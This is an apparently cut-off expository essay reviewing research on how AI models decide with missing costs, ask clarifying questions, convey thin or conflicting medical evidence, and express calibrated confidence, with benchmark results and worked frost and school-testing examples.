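Sometimes the assistant can estimate how likely something is but doesn't know how bad each mistake would be for the user. For example, it can estimate the chance of frost, but the user has to say how much she would mind losing her plants or covering them unnecessarily.

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models notice such a gap. In one case, a college must decide whether to offer support to a student who has passed none of their courses. Unneeded support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above about 9%, the same threshold as in the triage example.

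Another version of the case replaces the cost of unneeded support with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes. The prompt is as long as before, but the model can no longer calculate the threshold. It should give the probability, say which cost is missing and make no decision.

Half of the test cases lacked one or both costs. When asked for a direct answer, the six models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11–43% of cases. Asking them to reason first or showing them a worked example raised this to at most 87%. After training on such cases, they got 85–99.7% right.

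When nothing was missing, the trained models still chose an action that contradicted their own probability estimate in 12–27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues therefore split the work between two trained versions of each model. One checks whether any cost is missing and passes complete cases to the other, which decides. For five of the six models, this gave the best overall results, handling 88–99% of cases correctly.

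The test treats every missing cost as a reason not to decide, which is stricter than the rule for asking questions. Suppose the chance of frost is 50% and the gardener hasn't said how much frost covers cost. With $100 worth of plants at risk, she should buy covers if they cost less than $50. If covers in local shops always cost less than that, the assistant can recommend them without asking. If the chance of frost is 15%, the cut-off is $15 and the price could change the decision. The assistant can then ask the price or say "cover them if it costs you less than $15".

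### Asking or giving a conditional answer

An answer like that lets the user supply the missing fact without another exchange. "Cover them if your garden is in a hollow; otherwise leave them" leads to the same decisions as asking about the hollow, so it is worth the same $6.25, and she only has to read a few more words.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to handle an ambiguous request: guess, answer several readings at once, or ask. It scores accuracy out of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each question and each word of the final answer. Asking beats guessing if it is expected to raise accuracy by more than the penalty for the question. Covering several readings beats guessing if the gain is more than the penalty for the extra words. For example, if the penalty is 0.7 points per word, 12 extra words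 need to raise accuracy by more than 8.4 points.

Some models responded poorly to these penalties. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked a question in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty for asking, and in 50% when each question lost 20 points. Gemini 3 Flash asked less often under the same penalty, dropping from 34% to 22%, but it often covered several interpretations even when the penalty for extra words was very high. A much smaller model that Berant and colleagues trained for the task dropped from 55% to 18%.

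A conditional answer works best when there are few cases and the user can tell which one applies. Three yes-or-no facts can produce eight cases, which is a lot to read on a phone and even harder to follow by ear while driving. A conditional answer also fails if a gardener doesn't know whether her garden counts as a hollow, unless the assistant explains how to tell. The simulated users in Berant and colleagues' tests always knew which reading they meant, so the tests favour answers that cover several readings. Conditional answers have an advantage when the missing fact is private, such as a medical condition, because the user can apply the advice without disclosing that fact.

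### How questions affect the people who answer them

Answering a question takes little effort, but it may change how carefully people read the advice that follows. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, then made a recommendation that followed their replies. For the other half, it answered at once.

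Each person received one good recommendation and two that broke a requirement stated in the original request. In one case, the user had asked for a lock within one week and preferred one they could install without help. The assistant recommended a lock they could install themselves, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
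| Good recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, and most found that the questions took little effort. They also asked for preference-based changes to fewer recommendations (11%, against 19%), so the questions partly worked. They didn't differ significantly from the other group in how much they trusted the assistant or how often they opened its sources. They pointed out the planted mistake somewhat less often (30%, against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance.

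Participants were more likely to miss mistakes in the parts of the recommendation the assistant had asked them about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a mistake there, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it, or that they look less closely at a paragraph that matches their wishes. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

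The experiment also can't show whether questions lead to better decisions overall, because the researchers fixed the number of mistakes in advance and no participant had to use the lock they chose. A real assistant that asks good questions should make fewer mistakes. But if people accepted faulty advice at the rates in this experiment, questions would have to reduce the share of faulty recommendations by a quarter just to keep people from accepting more of them. Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer they asked the user about, since users are least likely to catch mistakes there.

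## Answering when research is thin or disputed

Sometimes nobody has established the fact a person needs. Suppose someone asks whether a supplement will help her sleep, and the only evidence is two small trials with opposite results. A grader has no correct answer to compare the reply with, but it can check whether the reply accurately describes which way the evidence points, how strong it is, and why the sources differ.

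*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes similar checks in a five-point scale for medical answers. False certainty about an ambiguous case gets the lowest grade. To earn a 4, an answer must match its confidence to the evidence and separate established facts from uncertain or missing ones. For a 5, it must also explain the main sources of doubt and, where relevant, suggest a next step that would reduce them.

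Thin evidence is normal in medicine. *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) cites a study of 1,567 treatments and other interventions covered by Cochrane, a non-profit whose volunteer experts write systematic reviews. These reviews gather the studies on a question, judge their quality and combine their results. Only about one in ten interventions had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome, and well over half had evidence of low or very low certainty.

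### Certainty of the evidence and strength of the advice

Those ratings come from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system described in the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013). Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. In Guideline Central's *Certainty in the Evidence*, high certainty means high confidence that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low certainty means the true effect is probably considerably different from it.

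Evidence from randomised trials starts with a higher rating than evidence from observational studies. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, contradict each other, address a slightly different question or give an imprecise estimate, or if studies with disappointing results probably went unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

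The strength of a recommendation is judged separately from the strength of the evidence. Panels that write medical guidelines use "we recommend" for a strong recommendation and "we suggest" for a weak one, according to the American Heart Association's *GRADE Terminology for Strength of Recommendation and Criteria for Evidence Certainty Assessment*. Schünemann and colleagues give an example of a weak recommendation based on strong evidence. Good trials show that, for some patients with advanced lung cancer, adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy extends life by a few months on average but also causes harm. Patients differ in how they weigh the extra months against the harm, so a panel may only suggest the combination.

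Panels can sometimes justify firm advice on weak evidence. *Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, a table from the GRADE guidelines, includes a patient on the blood thinner warfarin who has bleeding inside the skull. Only low-quality evidence suggests that plasma or vitamin K helps, but a panel can still firmly recommend treatment because the patient may otherwise die. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* generally discourages firm advice on weak evidence but allows it in five kinds of situation. In all five, the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved the advice wrong.

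This is how the action threshold works. Suppose the gardener can't get covers, the chance of frost is 50%, and one poor trial suggests that watering the soil beforehand saves half of the plants. Even if she thinks the trial has only a 10% chance of being right, watering is worth $2.50 on average (10% × 50% × $50 of plants saved). A can of water costs a few cents, so an assistant can firmly advise her to water the soil while admitting that it probably won't help.

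A grader has to check the advice separately from the account of the evidence. An assistant overclaims if it gives good advice but presents weak evidence as solid. If it says the evidence is weak and then declines to advise, it may withhold the only part of the answer that the person asking could use.

### Tests against systematic reviews

Evaluators can grade AI answers against the conclusions of systematic reviews. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano et al., 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, giving them the studies behind each conclusion as full articles or abstracts. Models had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. They could also answer "uncertain effect", meaning the reviewers had analysed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion, or "insufficient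 data", meaning there was too little to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 60%. Models did best when the answer was "higher" or "lower". Every model did poorly when the answer was "uncertain effect", and the better models often answered "no difference" instead. That mistake could lead someone to choose the cheaper of two treatments in the belief that they work equally well, when nobody knows how they compare and the cheaper one may be much worse.

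Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study taken alone supported the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. The comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also judged what each study showed on its own. The results from a second prompt support their conclusion better. It told models to grade the quality of each study first, but this didn't consistently help, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

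The answer labels leave out the strength of the evidence, which readers need. "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" both count as "lower", so a model gets no credit for distinguishing them. Polzak and colleagues also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers found a difference but were very unsure of it. Models are most likely to overclaim or equivocate in these cases, where the evidence favors one answer but is weak.

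Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested what models know without giving them any documents. They had GPT-4o turn about 8,500 Cochrane abstracts into questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "not enough evidence". GPT-5 got 67.8% right and GPT-4o-mini 60.3%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that always said "yes" would have scored 60.6%, since "yes" was the correct answer to 5,167 of the 8,530 questions in GPT-5's results.

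GPT-5 answered "not enough evidence" on only 37% of the questions where that was correct, and only 30% of its "not enough evidence" answers were right. Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key, since only 86 of the 100 questions that Wang and Chen checked by hand were fully consistent with their abstracts. Much of the problem was lack of access to the right review. On questions that models had first got wrong, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 79% when it could read that review's abstract, but only to 23% with three other abstracts from a PubMed search.

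Wang and Chen also asked GPT-4o-mini whether evidence supported each of 2,581 American Heart Association recommendations. It was right 94% of the time. Its errors were concentrated in weak recommendations, with 115 there and only three on recommendations with the best evidence. Some of those errors are debatable, because a reader could fairly say that evidence doesn't support a recommendation based on expert opinion.

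The model rated evidence quality on a scale from 1 to 5. Evidence from several good trials averaged just over 4, while limited data and expert opinion averaged 3.6 to 3.8. The order was right, but a reader who saw a 3.7 would be unlikely to guess that the advice was based on such weak evidence.

### Evidence that should arouse suspicion

Weighing evidence also means comparing it with what is already known. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering 203 of the questions from Polzak and colleagues. They replaced the real treatment in both the question and the trial reports with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a poison such as mustard gas.

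Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. They chose "uncertain" more often without the trial reports, so they could to some extent recognise that the treatments were implausible. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was, on average, more than 13 percentage points higher than its rate for the real treatments. One model wrote that cocaine would not be part of an HIV treatment and questioned the article. Another accounted for a SIM card in a trial by suggesting that it might be some flat, absorbable material.

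The questions asked what a set of studies showed, so the results don't show that models will recommend poison to anyone who asks. A model that reports the studies accurately has arguably done its job. Taking the trials at face value is also reasonable when the treatment's name is an invented word, because a new drug would have an unfamiliar name too. But someone deciding about treatment needs to know both what the studies reported and that the result isn't credible. Mo and colleagues don't say exactly how implausible a result must be before a model should question it, only that the models they tested seemed to have no such threshold.

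### Scoring how an answer handles conflict

When sources disagree, an ordinary fact-check can miss the problem, because it accepts a claim if any source supports it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim against every source separately. A language model splits the answer into single claims and labels each source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

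- The count score is the share of claims that have at least one source on each side.
- The ratio score is the average, over all claims, of contradicting sources / (supporting sources + contradicting sources).

The count and ratio scores can detect overclaiming but not equivocation. Suppose three forecasts predict frost tonight and one doesn't. The claim "It will freeze" has a count score of 1 and a ratio score of 0.25. "It will probably freeze, though one forecast disagrees" scores 0 on both, because a source that supports part of a claim counts as supporting it. "Forecasts for tonight differ" also scores 0 on both, even though it doesn't tell a gardener that most of them predict frost.

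On 2,293 test cases, the labelling found 90% of the conflicts, and 98% of those it flagged were real. Liu and colleagues then had three models write short reports on 100 topics with conflicting sources. The share of claims with sources on both sides was 51% for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered these figures by only one or two points. More detailed instructions did no better, and with them Qwen3's figure rose to 56%.

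These figures probably overstate how often the models overclaim. If a sentence in a report attributes one finding to source A and the opposite finding to source B, the method can split it into two claims and count both as conflicted, although the reader sees both sides. The scores also weight all sources equally, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a medical journal.

The scores can still help a model correct its answers. Liu and colleagues gave four models information about the conflicts behind their answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by one to four points. However, one model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, then abandoned that answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

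Other researchers got a much larger effect from a simple instruction. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of known conflicts between sources that a reply pointed out. With an ordinary prompt, the share ranged from 38% for GPT-4o to 68% for OpenAI's o3. It rose by 8 to 28 percentage points when the prompt asked for conflicts. This measure gives credit for mentioning a disagreement, whereas ConflictScore penalises each one-sided claim, so a reply can improve a lot on one and hardly at all on the other.

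Nachshoni and colleagues also read 160 replies from four models and found faults in half of them. In 42% of the faulty replies, the model gave one answer and left out the others. In 17% it merged the answers into a vaguer one, for example by averaging two numbers, and in 13% it invented an explanation to reconcile them. It avoided the question in only 5%.

### Real and apparent conflicts

Sources can seem to disagree when they describe different situations. If one forecast predicts frost in the valley and another predicts a mild night on the hill, both can be right. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, built a benchmark around this distinction. It has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts of medical or biological studies, and sorts the evidence into four states:

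- **Compatible:** the findings agree or complement each other.
- **Apparent conflict:** the findings seem opposed, but the conditions that the studies report explain why both can be true.
- **Substantive conflict:** the findings are opposed and nothing in the abstracts reconciles them.
- **Insufficient evidence:** the abstracts don't address the relationship in the question.

One study found that an oxidised form of LDL cholesterol makes cells release more of a protein called cytochrome c, while another suggested the opposite. This conflict is only apparent, because the first study used muscle cells from the human aorta and the second used a kind of white blood cell. Some studies in rats found that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, which helps control blood pressure, while others found that it inhibits renin. The abstracts don't explain the difference, so this conflict is substantive. A difference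 in laboratory methods isn't enough to make a conflict only apparent.

Eight models classified the state of the evidence from the question and abstracts. On average, they correctly identified 81% of the compatible cases and 77% of those with insufficient evidence, but only about half of each kind of conflict, apparent or substantive. They labelled 35% of the substantive conflicts as apparent, treating findings as reconcilable when the reviewers had found no way to reconcile them.

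Zhang and colleagues then had models answer the questions. For a substantive conflict, a model had to choose one main conclusion, justify it from the abstracts, and mention the opposing findings as limitations. Two reviewers had approved a reference answer to each question, and the benchmark included only conflicts in which one conclusion was clearly better supported. If the reviewers judged the evidence correctly, a reply that lists both sides without choosing one is equivocating.

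The table shows how five of the models answered the 780 substantive conflicts when the prompt named the state and told them to choose. The shares are calculated from the reported counts and percentages.

| Model | Matched the reference | No main conclusion | Another conclusion with support in a source | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34% | 21% | 28% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 19% | 32% | 23% | 26% |
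| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 13% | 55% | 16% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10% | 67% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4% | 86% | 4% | 6% |

Across all eight models, 69% of the failures had no main conclusion, and only about 1% came from misreading the evidence. Instructing the models to choose raised the share of replies with a justified choice from 6% to 17%, but the replies also contained more contradictions and more reasons that the abstracts didn't support.

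The 69% figure is an imperfect measure of equivocation. A reply that declines to choose fails under the grading instructions, "even if scientifically defensible". The reviewers approved or rejected answers that software had proposed, and they agreed on about 88% of these decisions. This agreement doesn't show that two experts working separately would have picked the same conclusion.

In one case, the reference links a gene variant to a higher risk of bowel cancer. Gemini 3.6 Flash concluded that the variant lowers the risk and cited a meta-analysis from the abstracts it had received. The benchmark counts this as a failure. If it accepted all such supported conclusions, Gemini's score would rise from 34% to 62%. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning off or at a minimum, so they might do better with more reasoning.

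The benchmarks also reward different replies. A reply that only sets out two opposing findings can get full marks for identifying the conflict on Nachshoni and colleagues' benchmark, but it fails Zhang and colleagues' test. A reply that gives the better-supported conclusion and then the dissenting studies can pass both.

To measure equivocation fairly, an evaluator would need some questions where the evidence favors one answer and some where it is balanced. The equivocation rate is the share of replies to the first kind that reach no conclusion, and the overclaiming rate is the share of replies to the second kind that reach a firm one. Using both measures would identify models that never commit to an answer as well as those that always do. Zhang and colleagues' set of conflicts has only questions where the evidence favors one answer, so it can't show whether the models that choose more often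 also do so when the evidence is balanced.

### The case against a single verdict

In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a verdict such as "true" or "refuted" is the wrong output for many health claims, no matter how good the system is. They asked five clinical experts to check claims from Reddit. For each claim, the experts read the original post and ten abstracts of randomised trials, then chose one of six verdicts, from "supports" to "refutes", and explained their choice.

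In the last of three rounds, the experts each judged five claims, and 20 of the 25 verdicts were "no relevant abstracts". Often no suitable trial could exist. Nobody will run a trial to test whether grapefruit interferes with two epilepsy drugs if it would be impractical or of little use to medicine, and assigning people to smoke would be unethical.

Agreement on the verdicts was also low, with a kappa of 0.124, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This understates how much the experts agreed, because kappa can be low when most verdicts are the same, and all five experts chose "no relevant abstracts" for three of the five claims. Five claims are too few to show how often experts disagree in general.

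The experts' reasons for disagreeing are more persuasive than the number of disagreements. One person with cystic fibrosis had read that pineapple juice is good for sinus problems, a claim that leaves out how soon the juice should work. If it means "within days", it is false, but experts might still disagree about how serious the error is. One might call it a small inaccuracy because the juice may help a little in time, while another might call it a dangerous falsehood because it could draw people away from better treatments. Experts who chose different verdicts often gave similar explanations and accepted each other's as valid.

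Some claims also rest on a mistaken premise. A person whose ADHD medicine seemed to stop working late in the menstrual cycle asked about herbs that "regulate" the cycle. The experts thought the person was wrong to link the medicine's effect to the cycle. Assessing only the herbs would not have corrected that belief or helped with the person's real problem. Joseph and colleagues therefore propose a conversation in which the system asks what the person means, corrects false assumptions, and steers towards a related question that research can answer, or abstains if there is none.

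But the person with sinus problems still has to decide whether to drink the juice and whether to keep using the prescribed treatment. An assistant can advise on both without judging whether the claim is true. Both imagined experts could agree that she shouldn't rely on the juice in place of treatment. GRADE separates the recommendation from the rating of the evidence for the same reason, and a panel can recommend an action while rating the evidence for it as very low.

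In March 2026, Trip Database, a search service for medical evidence, described trying two versions of each AI answer, a short one for making a decision and a longer one that shows the trials, gaps and indirect comparisons behind it. The two versions usually reached the same conclusion, and the company treats a difference as a warning that the evidence is fragile. These findings come from the company's experience with a handful of examples, not from a study of what doctors did with the answers.

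Joseph and colleagues make a good case against grading an assistant only on its verdicts, but their argument doesn't justify leaving people without advice. When experts agree on what to do and differ only on how to label a claim, an assistant should give the shared advice and can leave out the label.

### Three answers to one question

During the Covid pandemic, schools had to decide whether pupils and staff who had been near an infected person should stay home for ten days or keep attending as long as they tested negative each day. Suppose a head teacher asks an AI assistant whether daily testing leads to more infections.

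The main evidence is one trial in schools, which Polzak and colleagues used as a test question. Schools that tested daily had 0.96 times the rate of symptomatic infections seen in schools that used isolation, and the data were consistent with anything from 0.75 to 1.22 times. The trial supported the conclusion that daily testing was no worse than isolation. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on all infections uncertain, because that range is wide and many staff test results were missing. None of the 24 models gave the reviewers' answer, and DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference".

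An overclaiming answer would be: "Daily testing is just as safe as isolation. A trial found no difference in infections." The head teacher can act on this by ending isolation, which would be sensible for many schools. But she would end it even if a pupil at her school were having chemotherapy, because the answer leaves out that infections might rise by a fifth or more.

An equivocating answer would read, "Some research suggests that daily testing may be comparable to isolation, but the data have limitations and experts differ. Schools should weigh the benefits and risks." Every part of this is true, but a school administrator who reads it still doesn't know what the trial comparing the two policies found or how large the risk might be, so she will probably keep her current policy.

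A useful answer would be: "The evidence doesn't clearly favour either policy. In the one trial, schools that tested daily had about 4% fewer infections with symptoms, but the true effect could be anywhere from 25% fewer to 22% more. Many staff tests were missing, so the effect on infections without symptoms is even less certain. Daily testing is a reasonable choice if missed lessons are your main concern, but isolation is more cautious if someone at the school would be in serious danger from Covid."

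With this answer, she can estimate that if she expects ten symptomatic infections under isolation, daily testing would lead to roughly seven to twelve. She can then weigh two extra infections, near the worst end of that range, against up to ten days at home for every contact. A head teacher with a pupil on chemotherapy can use the same numbers and choose isolation.

A grader using Polzak and colleagues' five labels would probably label both the equivocating answer and the useful one "uncertain effect" and give them the same mark. To tell them apart, the grader would also have to check whether each answer includes the size of the possible effect, the reason for the doubt, and the circumstances in which each policy makes sense.

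## Putting confidence into words

The best of those three answers gave the head teacher numbers she could apply to her own school. Many replies express confidence only through words such as "probably" or "I think". The model internally estimates how likely a claim is to be true, then puts that estimate into words. The reader forms a belief from those words and uses it to decide. Any of these three steps, the estimate, the wording or the reader's interpretation, can fail while the other two work.

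Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of frost, and the gardener will buy covers if she thinks the chance is above 20%. She could end up leaving her seedlings uncovered in three ways:

- **The estimate fails.** The model puts the chance at 5% and writes "very unlikely", which she correctly takes to mean about 5%.
- **The wording fails.** The model puts the chance at 50% but writes "There won't be a frost tonight".
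- **The reading fails.** The model puts the chance at 50% and writes "Frost is a real possibility". Most people would take that to mean about even odds, but she takes it to mean 10%.

An evaluator who sees only a person's decision can't tell what went wrong. The AI's answer might have needed a better forecast, a different phrase to express its confidence, or a number instead of a phrase.

Researchers can't observe a model's internal confidence directly, so they usually estimate it from the probability the model assigns to its answer as it writes, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* compared these estimates with the hedges and percentages that models write, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. The internal probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed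 by agreement between repeated answers, then hedges, then stated percentages. In that setting, models lost some calibration when they put their confidence into words.

### A definition that includes the reader

The term "linguistic calibration" goes back to Mielke and colleagues, who applied it to single claims in 2022. They called a chatbot calibrated if the confidence it expressed in an answer matched the chance that the answer was right. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Mielke and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict how much confidence the chatbot should express.

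A long answer is harder to judge, because it contains many claims and nobody knows in advance which of them a reader will need. The definition by Band and colleagues avoids this problem by testing the reader's forecasts instead of the text, and much of the later work builds on it. Someone makes an open-ended request, such as "write a note about this patient", and the model writes a text, z. Later the reader faces a question, x, such as which disease the patient has. A reader function, f, turns the question and the text into a probability for each possible answer:

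f(x, z) = the reader's forecast after reading z

The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if these forecasts are calibrated.

Ideally, developers would reward a model for the decisions its readers go on to make, but few could trace those decisions. Band and colleagues reward the forecast instead, with the log score, a proper scoring rule:

reward = log f(x, z)_y

Here y is the right answer, so the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to it. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of frost. If the text leads the gardener to put the chance at 60%, the average reward is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4, or −0.67. If it leads her to put the chance at 95%, the average reward falls to −1.23. The model therefore earns the highest average reward by writing text that leads her to the probability the evidence supports.

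### Training a model to convey its confidence

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. They call the first stage "summary distillation". Before this training, the small model writes several paragraphs in reply to the same request, and a larger model merges them into one, with confidence statements that reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the band Alt-J and 5% name Blur, the summary gives Alt-J with high confidence and mentions Blur as unlikely. The small model then learns to write such summaries directly.

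The second stage, decision-based reinforcement learning, uses the log score. The model writes a paragraph, and a simulated reader made up of two other language models uses it to answer a related trivia question. One lists the answers the paragraph offers, and the other gives each a probability. The more probability the right answer gets, the higher the reward. A penalty keeps the model's writing close to the summaries it has already learned to produce, so that it can't easily exploit quirks of the simulated reader.

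Band and colleagues then tested the paragraphs on people, whom they told to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. They compared the trained model with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained only to be correct:

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Readers' answers that were right | Readers' calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only to be correct | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| After summary distillation | 57.4% | 0.163 |
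| After both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

The error of 0.404 nearly equals the share of wrong answers, as one would expect if readers believed nearly everything the model wrote. After both stages, readers were right about as often as before but had a much better idea of when they might be wrong.

The training carried over to other subjects, though less completely. On biomedical questions, with a simulated reader, the calibration error fell from 0.62 to 0.34. For claims in short biographies, a task the model had not been trained on, it fell from 0.60 to 0.27. The share of correct claims also rose, from 40% to 47%, partly because the model made vaguer claims that were easier to get right.

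A model that knows more doesn't necessarily convey its confidence well. On the trivia questions, simulated readers of GPT-4's paragraphs were right 78% of the time, compared with 65% for the trained Llama model's readers, but the calibration error of GPT-4's readers was twice as large (0.22 against 0.11). Asking GPT-4 to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities reduced the error only to 0.21.

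The guarantee holds only for readers who interpret the text as the definition assumes. If a model writes "likely" for events that happen 70% of the time, it is miscalibrated for a reader who takes the word to mean 90%. Band and colleagues' model avoided much of this problem by writing many percentages, which the simulated and human readers understood in nearly the same way. The paper leaves open how well the method would work with more ambiguous phrases. The guarantee also assumes that readers rely on the text alone, so it doesn't cover a gardener who has already seen a forecast and counts it twice.

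Later researchers have worked on separate parts of the problem. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to use hedges that match their own confidence, based on a meta-analysis of how people read 35 common expressions. The training improves the wording but can't correct a bad confidence estimate, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer will still use a confident phrase. Others have replaced the single assumed reader with a range of readers, or have studied readers of several languages.

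### Whether hedges track errors

Most people don't ask an assistant how sure it is, so the hedges it adds unprompted matter most. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) studied these hedges in five models whose weights anyone can download. It posed 142 factual questions, both in full and with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

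The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, with the share ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge signaled a higher risk of error, but the models hedged only about one answer in six. Given a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one, a reader going by the wording alone would identify the wrong one 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by guessing.

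Whether these hedges would help someone depends on how sure that person needs to be before acting. A hedged answer had a 36% chance of being right and an unhedged one about 60%. Someone who needs an answer to be at least 50% likely to be right would act on the unhedged answers and check the hedged ones. Someone who needs to be 80% sure would check both kinds, so the hedges would make no difference.

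Hedging was no better at showing when a model had guessed what the question meant. When the key detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, 52% of their answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of those to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing.

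The figure of 75.3% depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. Sadi and colleagues counted "I think" and "might" as hedges but grouped "likely" and "generally" with plain statements. Some of the "unhedged" errors may therefore have contained a mild warning. The models were also instructed to answer concisely and ran with little or no extended reasoning, which may have reduced hedging.

A reader could in principle learn how often a particular model is right when it uses a given hedge, just as the gardener could learn from a record of cold nights that "98%" meant 50%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tried this with software. They collected human readings of 115 expressions from earlier studies and used them to predict which answers from two models were wrong. The predictions beat chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but did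 worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. They then calculated new values for each expression from a model's own record of right and wrong answers. These values predicted errors better than other methods that need only one answer from the model.

Such a record is useful only if the model's words keep the same meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this for 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, it calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where the model used that hedge. It measured this confidence by how rarely the model's repeated answers contradicted the sentence. A model could use "perhaps" to mean 30% or 80%, as long as it did so consistently.

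What each hedge meant was fairly stable within one set of questions but less so across sets. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge differed from the model's confidence in new sentences with that hedge by 11 percentage points on similar questions and by 26 points on a different set. Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence, so readers often learned little from seeing "possibly" instead of "probably". Larger models used each hedge more consistently, but the differences in confidence between hedges were no clearer.

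Most models seemed to rank their hedges in the same order from one task to the next, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan excluded sentences without a hedge, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. Readers of these models should therefore pay more attention to whether a sentence is hedged than to which hedge it uses. However, a model can also repeat the same mistake across answers, as with Ellinger and Groh's models.

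### Finding words for a known probability

A model might choose poor words because its estimate of the probability is wrong. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* avoids this problem by supplying the probabilities. Nine models received 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a drug reaction. They had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimates were.

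A calibration score from 0 to 1 measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher values. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and it used the same phrase every time it was given the same estimates. Its phrases differed from standard definitions by an average of 8 percentage points. Most of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to make events sound more likely than they were.

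For uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the estimates. Giving them the most likely value and a measure of the uncertainty, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't improve their scores. The difficulty therefore seems to be in putting the uncertainty into words.

The low scores for uncertainty probably exaggerate the problem, because none of the sets of estimates was very spread out. For an event with a chance of about 50%, the estimates typically varied by about 7 points in the most uncertain case and by less than 2 in the most certain. A person might reasonably call all of these "somewhat certain", but a model scores lower if it leaves phrases unused. When the researchers compared the phrases with the actual spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even so, if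 a model uses the same phrase for nearly everything, readers can't tell a resilient estimate from a shaky one.

### How people read "likely"

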